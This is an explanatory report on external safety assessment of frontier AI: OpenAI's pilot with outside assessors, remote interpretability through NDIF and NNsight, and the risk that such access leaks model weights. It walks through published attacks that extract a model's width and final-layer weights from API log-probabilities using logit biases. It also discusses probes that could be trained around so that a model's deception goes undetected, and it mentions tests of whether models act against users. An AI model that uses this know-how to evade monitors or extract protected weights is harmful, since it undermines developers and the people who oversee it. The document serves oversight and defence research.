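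Training changes how a network stores information, so a probe that works on one checkpoint may be less accurate on the next, even if the model behaves the same way. The researcher would have to retest the probe at each stage on examples with known answers. Using the probe's readings in training is riskier. If OpenAI penalised the model whenever a probe detected deception, training could favour forms of deception that the probe misses, and Goodfire's tool would become less useful as a check.

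Goodfire's own research gives some reason for optimism. Nick Cammarata, who works there, argues that most neurons in larger language models represent one central concept and related ideas. In a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the units he counted had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this an important advance but rejects claims that interpretability is nearly solved. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to may not be enough to detect a plan to deceive someone, because the plan could involve thousands of neurons that each have a harmless function.

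A recent architecture change adds another reason to want evidence from inside the model. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI's models can now think for longer before generating each token of their chain of thought. This seems to make them more capable, but more of their reasoning may now happen outside the written text, which could make Apollo's question about detectable reasoning harder to answer from transcripts alone.

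Analysing a model's internal computations requires at least some of its activations. Goodfire's agreement therefore appears to be the clearest public commitment so far to something close to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues found no public sign of in January. It is less clear whether Goodfire can also use gradients or run any code it likes, or whether it can only apply its platform to data that OpenAI selects. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises Goodfire's promise of "deep access" as the vaguest of the four.

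### Independent assessment or contracted research

OpenAI lists Goodfire among its independent assessors, but the work looks more like contracted research. OpenAI pays for it, and the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Goodfire has said it will publish some of what it learns as the collaboration progresses, but it hasn't promised a report that reaches a verdict on a particular model or safety claim. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or provide additional evidence for them. Finding and fixing a fault in a training run is useful, but it doesn't fit that description.

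The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls outside work that extends a developer's own capabilities "supplementation." It distinguishes this from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders choose their own methods to test a developer's safety claims. Goodfire uses its own methods, but its stated purpose is closer to supplementation.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion earlier in the year, The Information reported. Goodfire, which its investors had valued at $1.25 billion in February, preferred to stay independent and sell its technology to several developers. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire won't simply do what OpenAI wants, but a company that hopes to sell to developers has reason not to embarrass one of the largest. Anthropic is a small investor in Goodfire, so if Goodfire published something damaging about OpenAI, readers could suspect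 it of favoring Anthropic.

OpenAI is also paying Apollo, but Apollo will publish its own conclusions on specific claims. AVERI, which published the access proposal with Apollo in May, refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested two ways to pay for audits on a larger scale: companies could contribute to a common fund, or each could pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor. OpenAI chose all four of its assessors, including the two it doesn't pay.

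Even if Goodfire publishes little that is alarming, it may have found serious faults and helped OpenAI fix them. That would be good for safety but wouldn't give outsiders much evidence of how safe the models had been.

### Altman's pledge and the terms OpenAI offered

On 12 September, Sam Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, whose access he described as "employee-like". Many safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of that, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Anthropic gives METR's team much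 wider access to its internal systems.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An employee with a concern that her managers don't share would therefore have to reveal it to the company before discussing it with Apollo.

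Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team ignored a monitor's warnings for a week. Apollo could look for the warnings in the monitoring records, if its access covers that model and that week. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the story. There is a reasonable case for a rule like this, because an engineer can be mistaken or know only part of what happened. But Apollo could address that by reporting the remark as unconfirmed and including OpenAI's response.

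OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The Hugging Face investigation is some evidence that access can grow, since the investigators' access went from two days to six and they received a much better set of transcripts. But they had to show that the first set was inadequate, and OpenAI decided whether to provide more.

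OpenAI has also arranged for the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board to read the full reports and speak directly to the assessors. This could stop managers from suppressing a finding internally, but the public will still see only the redacted versions.

The scope of the work may matter more than the lack of Slack access. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. Transluce's planned study of release decisions would come closest. Mother Jones goes further, arguing that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the magazine criticises are largely public.

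OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the company had agreed to let independent assessors examine its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge, which sets a much higher standard than the accord's clause as OpenAI describes it. A six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests might well satisfy that clause, and the accord is voluntary anyway. OpenAI can therefore claim to be meeting the accord while falling short of what Altman promised.

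### The three dismissed researchers

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had worked on the problem at OpenAI. The company fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation.

The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported the matter herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

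OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. The researchers believed they were really fired for advocating safety, and published an open letter. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI replied that there had been a further breach of trust that the researchers' statements left out. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it strongly supported the letter's requests on open discussion and safety auditing. OpenAI hasn't made the evidence public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

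The dispute affects the pilot either way. Employees on Apollo's approved list know that a colleague lost his job after dealing with outside evaluators, but may not know what he did wrong, so they could easily decide to say as little as possible. Clear written rules on what employees may tell assessors, with protection for those who follow them, would help more than general assurances that OpenAI encourages debate.

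All three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why they had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak wrote that auditors need the same access as an employee and shouldn't be "hired to do a specific job". His objection applies most directly to Goodfire, but Apollo Research, METR and Transluce also have set tasks.

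### Doubts about what Apollo can conclude

As of early December 2026, none of the four organisations appears to have published findings from the pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project. This might leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale made a similar point about the access limits. It is unclear whether OpenAI tightened the terms after November or the report describes restrictions Apollo had already disclosed.

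Apollo's right to explain those limits could be one of the most useful parts of its agreement. If Apollo can't properly test one of OpenAI's four claims, it can say so in its report and explain why, so readers won't have to guess whether an omission means the models passed.

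## Remote experiments on open models through the National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers without an agreement like Goodfire's can still study the activations of models whose weights are public. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), developed at Northeastern University in Boston, hosts such models and lets researchers read and change their internals over the internet for free. It gives no access to Claude, Gemini or the GPT models that OpenAI sells. NDIF's *The Fabric* contrasts the service with these products, which offer only black-box access.

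NDIF solves a problem of cost and hardware. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion weights. But at two bytes per weight it takes up 810 gigabytes, and the high-end graphics processors (GPUs) many laboratories use have 80 gigabytes each. To run the model, a researcher would need at least eleven of them and the engineering skill to split the model between them. Bau (2024), NDIF's director, estimates in the memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that models beyond about 100 billion weights are out of reach for most academics in practice.

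### The models that interpretability researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) introduced the system in *NNsight and NDIF*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. They also tried to measure how far research lags behind the best models. They started with the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability research and kept the 184 that involved experiments on the internals of open-weight models. For each, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent.

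Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent, although much better open models had become available. In 2019 and 2020, the median public model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think engineering and infrastructure explain part of the gap, which is plausible, but their data can't separate this cause from others. Researchers may prefer a small model because it is easier to analyse, or because earlier papers used it and they want comparable results. The figures are approximate, since the papers came from the citations of a single survey and the team estimated some missing MMLU scores from models of similar size.

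Whatever its cause, the gap limits what researchers can learn about current frontier models from this work. A model that does little better than guessing on an exam probably won't notice that someone is testing it, so it is a poor subject for studying evaluation awareness.

### From a few lines of code to a result

NDIF's users write their experiments in NNsight, a free Python library built on PyTorch, a widely used software package for neural networks. One example in the paper uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the same family. The experiment sets three neurons in a middle layer to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the", and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

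In the published design, an experiment like this goes through six steps:

1. The researcher opens a block of code, gives the prompt, and adds a setting that tells NNsight to run the block remotely. Her computer holds only an outline of the model, with the names and sizes of its parts but no weights.
2. NNsight doesn't execute the lines inside the block. It records each operation in an intervention graph, which is a map of the researcher's operations and their connections to the model's own computation. A "getter" takes a value from the model into her code, and a "setter" puts a value from her code into the model.
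3. NNsight converts the graph to JSON, a common text format, and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF's server puts the request in a queue and then passes it to the GPUs that hold the model. If several GPUs share the model, each one receives the whole graph.
5. The model processes the prompt. When it reaches a layer that the graph refers to, the server runs the researcher's operations, and the model continues from the altered values.
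6. The server deletes intermediate values once nothing else in the graph needs them. It keeps those that the researcher marked with the command `.save()`, and her computer downloads them.

The graph can't contain loops. For example, a researcher can't set a value in layer 5 using the result of layer 20 from the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. She would need two runs. NNsight can bundle them into a single request, called a session, so that she doesn't have to download a value from the first run and upload it for the second.

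NNsight also supports gradients and training. A researcher can train a probe, or a small add-on that modifies the model's behaviour, on NDIF's machines and download only the finished result. NDIF therefore provides what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, though the weights of these open models don't need to be kept secret.

### An activation-patching experiment

Researchers use activation patching to find where in a network a piece of information affects the answer. They save an activation while the model processes one prompt, then insert it while the model processes another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use two prompts that differ only in the landmark: "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". When they copy an activation from an early layer of the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's answer changes from "Paris"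 to "Rome".

A changed answer shows that the patch had an effect but not how strong it was. Researchers often measure the strength with a logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose a researcher copies in the opposite direction. The Louvre prompt is her "clean" prompt, the Colosseum prompt is her "corrupted" one, and she inserts the clean activation into the corrupted run. The results might be:

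| Run | Logit difference | Odds between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 3.0 | About 20 to 1 for Paris |
| Corrupted prompt | −1.0 | About 2.7 to 1 for Rome |
| Corrupted prompt with the clean activation inserted | 2.0 | About 7.4 to 1 for Paris |

Recovery is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75

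A recovery of 0 would mean the patch changed nothing, and a recovery of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean result. The 0.75 is good evidence that this activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. It doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's knowledge of the Louvre is in that layer, because each layer passes information to the next. A patch one layer later might also recover 0.75, so the figures for different layers needn't add up to 1.

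If the researcher runs this experiment through NDIF, very little has to travel between her computer and the server:

| Sent to NDIF | Used only on the server | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, the layer and token to patch, the copying instruction, the formula for the logit difference | Weights, activations, all other logits | Three logit differences |

The server returns only the values the researcher chooses to save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' code for the landmark example saves the model's entire output and picks the most likely word afterwards. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so two 12-token prompts together produce about 3 million logits, or 6 megabytes at two bytes per logit. Calculating the differences on the server reduces the download to a few bytes.

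To map the effect across the model, she would repeat the patch for every layer and token. With 32 layers and 12 tokens, that takes 384 patched runs. The paper also provides NNsight code for attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate all 384 effects at once. The researcher runs each prompt once and does one backward pass. She then multiplies the difference between the two prompts' activations at each point by the gradient there. This method assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in the activation, so she should check the largest estimates with real patches.

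### How users share one model

NDIF keeps one copy of a model loaded and runs users' experiments on it in turn, whereas users of an ordinary research cluster each reserve machines and load their own copy. In the published version, each request had its own run through the model. The team planned to later combine several users' prompts in one run, with each user's code restricted to that user's prompts.

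Sharing a model among researchers saves hardware but makes them wait. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated 1 to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on a single RTX 6000 Ada GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and individual waits became less predictable.

Other systems divide the work differently:

| System | Where the experiment's code runs | Do users share a loaded model? |
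|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cluster | On machines reserved for the researcher | No |
| Petals, a volunteer network | On the researcher's own computer | Yes |
| Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool | On a remote cluster | No |
| NDIF | On NDIF's servers | Yes |

With Petals, the researcher's computer downloads activations in the middle of a run, changes them, and sends them back. This is slow, but other users are safe from her code because it never leaves her machine. Garçon lets a researcher attach any code to a remote model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered that unsafe on a shared model, which is why each Garçon user needs a separate copy.

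NDIF aims to let users run code remotely on a shared model, so it has to stop one user's experiment from affecting another's. The server removes any changes to activations once the request that made them ends. Users work with a copy of the model's parameters, so they can't permanently alter the shared ones. They need the model provider's permission, because NNsight has to download the model's outline from Hugging Face, where providers control access.

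The intervention graph itself restricted users' code. The server received a list of operations that NNsight had recorded, such as adding two activations or copying one, rather than a free-form program. NNsight covered all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations, so researchers still had a lot of freedom.

### Changes to NNsight since the paper

Current versions of NNsight seem to work differently from the published design, in which a line that read a layer's output created a placeholder in the intervention graph. The description of version 0.8.4, from November 2026, doesn't mention an intervention graph. According to that description, researchers write ordinary Python, and the same line gets the real value once the model reaches the layer.

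According to a copy of NNsight's documentation from April 2026, when the program reaches the researcher's block, NNsight extracts the code before it can run, compiles it, and executes it in a separate thread, a strand of the program that runs alongside the model. The two take turns as the model works through its layers. The researcher still writes a block, adds the remote setting and marks what she wants to save, so her experience has hardly changed. But the published account of graphs, getters and setters is probably no longer a reliable guide to what the software does.

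This could weaken the paper's argument that sharing a model is safe. If the server now runs users' compiled Python, it faces more of the risk that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues saw in Garçon. NDIF apparently has some protection, because NNsight's January 2026 documentation has a section on a whitelist of the Python modules that remotely executed code can use. A whitelist is harder to secure than a fixed set of mathematical operations, since Python code can often reach a forbidden function indirectly.

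With open models, the damage from a failure would be limited. A malicious user might disrupt other people's experiments or see their unpublished work, but she would gain nothing by stealing weights she can download legally. With a closed model, the same failure could let her steal the weights, the developer's most valuable asset, so the developer would need much stronger evidence about the current software than the paper provides.

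### Speed on a private cluster and through NDIF

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested activation patching on a cluster node with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs and a 24-core Intel processor. Each test used a batch of 32 examples from a standard set of sentences. In one comparison, they ran NNsight directly on the node and then through an NDIF server on the same kind of hardware, using Meta's OPT models. They also compared the two methods on Llama 3.1. The table gives times in seconds:

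| Model | Loading, private node | Patching, private node | Setup, NDIF | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OPT 13B | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

The paper's claim that NDIF is faster for models with 3 billion or more weights holds only when loading time is counted. In its figures, patching itself took longer through NDIF at every model size, because requests and results have to cross a network. For OPT 66B, the first result, including loading, took about 26 seconds on the private node and 3 seconds through NDIF.

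That advantage shrinks as the researcher runs more batches, since she loads the model onto a private node only once. On these figures, the private node becomes faster than NDIF after about 27 batches with OPT 66B and about 114 with Llama 3.1 70B. With Llama 3.1 8B, a private node would finish 384 runs in a little over two minutes and NDIF in more than six, although bundling the runs into a session should reduce NDIF's time somewhat. For a researcher who has no H100s, a wait of a few minutes matters little, because NDIF gives her a result she couldn't otherwise get.

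The team compared NDIF with Petals on a smaller machine, with one RTX A6000 GPU and a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast when the researcher only wanted the model's output. NDIF was much faster at patching because it could change the activations and calculate the result on the server.

NNsight is not much faster than other interpretability libraries on a private machine. Patching Llama 3.1 8B took 0.335 seconds with NNsight and between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds with three alternatives. One of them, TransformerLens, took more than three times as long as NNsight to load the model, probably because it first converts the weights to its own format. The team recommended that people with their own hardware choose a library for its features and ease of use.

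None of these tests measured the public service under normal demand. NDIF runs on different GPUs, and a researcher's waiting time depends on how many other people are using the same model.

### Models, eligibility and funding

In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* featured four models: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-J 6B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-20B, so its inclusion doesn't mean NDIF has access to the models behind ChatGPT. NDIF's *Get Started* adds other sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and refers users to a status page for the full list.

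Researchers can also ask NDIF to load a model on demand, including training checkpoints. If an open model's developer has published its checkpoints, a researcher could track how a representation changes during training, as Goodfire plans to do at OpenAI. On-demand loading matters because the featured models are getting old. Llama 3.1 405B was nearly two years old in April 2026, and a finding about it may not hold for the newest open models, let alone the closed ones.

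NDIF's computers are free to use, but a researcher needs an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States. A researcher in Berlin with a co-author in Chicago would therefore qualify, although *Remote Execution*, the documentation for a separate probing tool called lmprobe, describes NDIF as restricted to users based in the United States. Researchers register through CILogon, which lets people sign in with a university account. Unlike the credit programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, NDIF doesn't require applicants to work on particular topics such as safety.

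NDIF's sign-up page and FAQ list no quota, so a researcher planning thousands of runs should ask about limits before designing a study around the service. Capacity is limited by the hardware NDIF uses on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois, which includes nodes with H200 and A40 GPUs. According to an unofficial copy of NDIF's website from June 2026, its share is one node of eight H200s and six nodes of four A40s. If that is right, the H200 node has about 1,130 gigabytes of GPU memory. Llama 3.1 405B would occupy 810 of them at two bytes per weight, so a second model of that size wouldn't fit on the node.

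According to NDIF, a grant from the US National Science Foundation pays for the project. This funding makes it independent of the companies whose models people study, but the free service depends on continued public money. The software would remain available without it. Anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware, and a university can set up its own server with the code in NDIF's *National Deep Inference Fabric* (2023), which has a permissive licence. People who don't write code can run experiments in a browser through Workbench, NDIF's web application. NDIF also works with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges to build its community of users.

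Commercial hosting is a limited alternative to NDIF. The usual software for serving open models to many customers, such as vLLM, originally returned only outputs, though NNsight now works with vLLM. Goodfire's Ember platform was closer to NDIF, but it is unclear whether Goodfire still offers it to outside researchers as a hosted service. Such a platform saves users time by giving them interpretations the company has already worked out, while NDIF gives them the raw activations, which they can use to test whether an interpretation is right.

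### The proposal to host closed models

NDIF's founders hoped from the start that closed models would become accessible in the same way. In his July 2024 memo, Bau presented the system as a middle way between closed models, which keep knowledge about the largest systems inside a few companies, and open models, which anyone can investigate but developers can't recall after release. His example of the risk of open release was the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people used to make sexual abuse images of children after Stability AI published its weights.

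Under Bau's proposal, researchers would study a closed model through NNsight while its weights stayed with the owner or a neutral host. He suggested that the National Science Foundation's service could be the first such host. A neutral host would also protect the outside researcher or company, which might not want to reveal its methods or training data to a competing developer.

To prevent theft, contracts would forbid users from extracting the weights, and the host would limit how much data could leave its servers. Researchers would rarely notice the limit, because they can do most of their work on the server and download only small results. Copying a very large model would take the entire download allowance of all users for many months, and the host should notice. These measures protect against copying the weights, but don't fully prevent users from learning about the model through the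 activations it returns.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built on Shevlane's structured access and set out to answer Bucknall and Trager's call for a research API with a working technical standard. They acknowledged that their system gave no access to GPT-4 or Claude, but argued that companies could adopt it without revealing their weights and encouraged them to do so.

There is little public sign that any company has opened a closed model to the kind of remote experiments NDIF runs. NDIF's pages from April 2026 describe only open models and mention no agreement with a developer of closed models. OpenAI's closest arrangement is a private contract with Goodfire, which brings its own platform, so other researchers can't submit experiments through it.

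Anthropic's staff already had their own tool, Garçon, by 2021, so a lack of suitable tools can't be the whole explanation. But a closed developer would have to make some technical changes before offering NNsight to outsiders. The library gives each user an outline of the model's architecture, including the number of layers and the size of each part, and Anthropic withholds the architecture even from METR's embedded team. A developer could hide this outline by using invented names and permitting only a few kinds of measurement, but researchers would then lose much of the freedom that makes NNsight useful. NNsight is also built for models written in PyTorch, so a company that uses other software would have to build its own version.

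The proposal wouldn't settle who gets access either. On NDIF, a model's provider decides who may use it, which hardly matters while most providers let almost anyone download their models. If Anthropic or OpenAI joined on the same terms, the company could admit a few favoured laboratories and refuse the rest. Bau's neutral host would help only if the host or a regulator chose the researchers, as a regulator does under the EU's Digital Services Act.

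Regulators may have more immediate use for such an interface. Bau expected NDIF's standards to support safety audits one day, and suggested that the project could serve as a model for regulatory systems. The European Commission can now ask for the ability to inspect and modify a model's state during an interaction, which is close to what NNsight does. A provider that wanted to comply without handing over its weights could offer the Commission's experts such an interface. The experts could then use methods they had already tested on open models instead of learning a new system for each company.

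## Remote experiments on closed weights and the risk of leaks

Under Bau's proposal for a neutral host, outsiders could experiment on a closed model without downloading it. But the host would have to send back results, which can contain enough information to reconstruct part of the model. Two groups showed this in 2024 by working out unpublished details of OpenAI's models from the log-probabilities its API returned, which contain much less information than activations.

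### What logits reveal about the last layer

The last step in a language model is a matrix multiplication. By then the model has reduced the prompt to a list of *d* activations, *h*, from which it computes the logits, *z*:

*z* = *Wh*

*W* is a grid of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns, where *d* is the model's width. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry in that token's row by the matching entry of *h* and adds up the products. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. For example, Meta's first LLaMA models had widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

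A list of 32,000 logits therefore depends on only a few thousand numbers, which forces the lists for different prompts into a pattern. Take a toy model with a width of two and four tokens, whose rows in *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1):

| Prompt | Activations *h* (hidden) | Logits *z* (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

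C's logits are B's minus A's. However many prompts an outsider tries, each new list of logits will be a combination of the first two, so she can infer that the width is two.

To do this with a real model, she puts the logits for *n* prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. If *H* contains the activations for those prompts, then *Q* = *WH*. The rank of *Q*, meaning the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed *d*. Once she has more than *d* varied prompts, the rank normally stops rising at *d*.

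Computers round their results, so real columns are never exact combinations of one another. Researchers instead calculate the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much its columns vary in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on the open model Pythia 1.4B in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* and found the drop at 2,047, one less than the model's true width.

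The same matrix reveals *W* up to an unknown linear transformation. For any invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*, *WH* equals (*WG*)(*G*<sup>−1</sup>*H*), so the logits alone aren't enough to tell whether the true weights are *W* or *WG*. In the toy case, placing the logits for A and B side by side gives a version of *WG*.

### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned full lists of logits. However, OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Combining these two features was enough to recover the full list.

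Suppose "harbour" has a logit of 5 and "storm" has a logit of 2. The attacker adds 10 to the logit for "storm", raising it to 12. A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so the log-probability of "storm" is now 7 above that of "harbour". She subtracts the 10 and learns that the original logit for "storm" was 3 below the one for "harbour". With five log-probabilities per query, she can compare four tokens with a reference token at once, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because she needs logits for only slightly more tokens than the width.

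Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to try this on five models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. The team recovered *W* only for ada and babbage, and did not recover it for the other three models in order to protect those models' weights.

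In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and used it on another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. They estimated that the model's width was at most 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that it was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty responses would inflate the estimate. That guess is less certain than a figure OpenAI has confirmed.

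Neither attack came close to copying a whole model. In LLaMA 65B, for example, *W* would contain about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. The earlier layers contain non-linear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to work back through them from the outputs. They also saw no immediate practical harm in someone learning the last layer.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Forbidding users to combine biases with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive, but an attacker can still measure the gap by raising a token's bias until the model picks that token. Removing the bias option would stop every method Finlayson and colleagues knew of, but customers have legitimate uses for it, such as blocking unwanted words. A developer can also mislead attackers by adding fake dimensions to *W*.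 Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that developers should consider leaving the leak unfixed. The pattern in a model's logits works as a signature that changes if the developer retrains the last layer, so an auditor could use it to check which model an API is serving or to detect an unannounced update. They thought these benefits outweighed the harm because a competitor gains little from knowing the model's width, though developers that treat their architecture as a trade secret evidently disagree.

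### Why activations reveal more

If a server returns *h* itself, a researcher can find the width by counting the entries. If it also returns the logits, she can calculate *W* exactly. In the toy case, the third token has logits of 3 for prompt A and 4 for prompt B. Its two weights, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, must satisfy *w*<sub>1</sub> + 2*w*<sub>2</sub> = 3 and 3*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> = 4, so both are 1. With *d* sufficiently varied prompts, she can solve for every token's weights at once using *W* = *QH*<sup>−1</sup>. Because she knows *H*, the result contains no unknown transformation.

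The method also works deeper in the network. Each layer consists largely of matrix multiplications with non-linear steps between them. These steps prevent someone who sees only outputs from recovering the earlier layers this way, but someone who can read the values just before and just after a multiplication can solve for that matrix and then move on to the next one. This is even easier with permission to change activations, because setting one input of the multiplication to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the output a column of the matrix.

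Gradients carry a similar risk. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Milli and colleagues showing that an attacker with access to the gradients of a small two-layer network could copy it almost exactly. The method doesn't scale to commercial language models, but it shows that developers can't assume gradients are safe to share.

Copying a weight matrix from activations takes a lot of data, because the researcher has to download roughly as many numbers as the matrix contains. For *W* in LLaMA 65B, that is about half a gigabyte at two bytes per number. Bau's proposed limit on downloads is therefore a sensible defence against weight theft, though it doesn't hide the architecture.

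### Restricting the results

A developer could withhold the activations and return only a single number, the score from a researcher's probe. But a researcher who designs her own probe can give the first activation a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, which makes the score equal to the first activation. With *d* such probes, one for each activation, she can read the complete list for a prompt.

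The developer would therefore have to limit how many probes she can run on each prompt. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar limit on logit biases and found several problems. The limit can't depend on the model's width, or it would reveal the width. The developer must track every user's queries, and one person with several accounts can get around the limit. That last problem is smaller if the developer admits only researchers whose identities it has checked.

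Averages are safer, but researchers can combine them to recover individual activations. If a server returns the average activation over 1,000 prompts and then over 999 of the same prompts, a researcher can work out the activation for the missing prompt from the two averages. Tlaie and Farrell suggest differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that no single item noticeably affects the result. The noise barely affects a finding that a probe is right 90 per cent of the time instead of 50, but it could hide a difference of one percentage point between two checkpoints.

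The main defences protect different things, so a developer would probably combine several:

| Defence | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Weights and data stay on the developer's premises | Few people can take part, and they remember what they see |
| Advance approval of code | The developer can reject an experiment that copies weights | Review is slow and can miss a disguised leak |
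| Limits on outputs | Nobody can download much of the model | Small outputs can still reveal the architecture |
| Aggregated results | Individual activations stay hidden | Overlapping averages reveal them, and noise hides small effects |
| Secure enclave | The evaluator can't see the weights, and the developer can't see the tests | It doesn't check whether an approved result is safe to release |

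In their March 2025 proposal, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work because the developer keeps full control of its weights and data. They thought mandatory visits weren't feasible yet, since governments might see foreign inspectors as spies and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Until countries agree on such an agency, they recommended voluntary visits with more than black-box access. METR's place inside Anthropic is one such voluntary arrangement, though it isn't clear that it includes access to activations.

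Tlaie and Farrell treated remote work as a problem of controlling a flow of information. The two sides need to keep their inputs private, stop the outputs from revealing too much, verify both inputs and outputs, and control who may do what throughout. Tlaie and Farrell also ranked possible threats by the attacker's resources and by how much intent each threat requires. The threats range from someone accidentally posting an API key in public to a government using an unknown software flaw to steal the weights. Encrypted logins and careful storage help prevent accidental leaks, but they may not stop a government attack.

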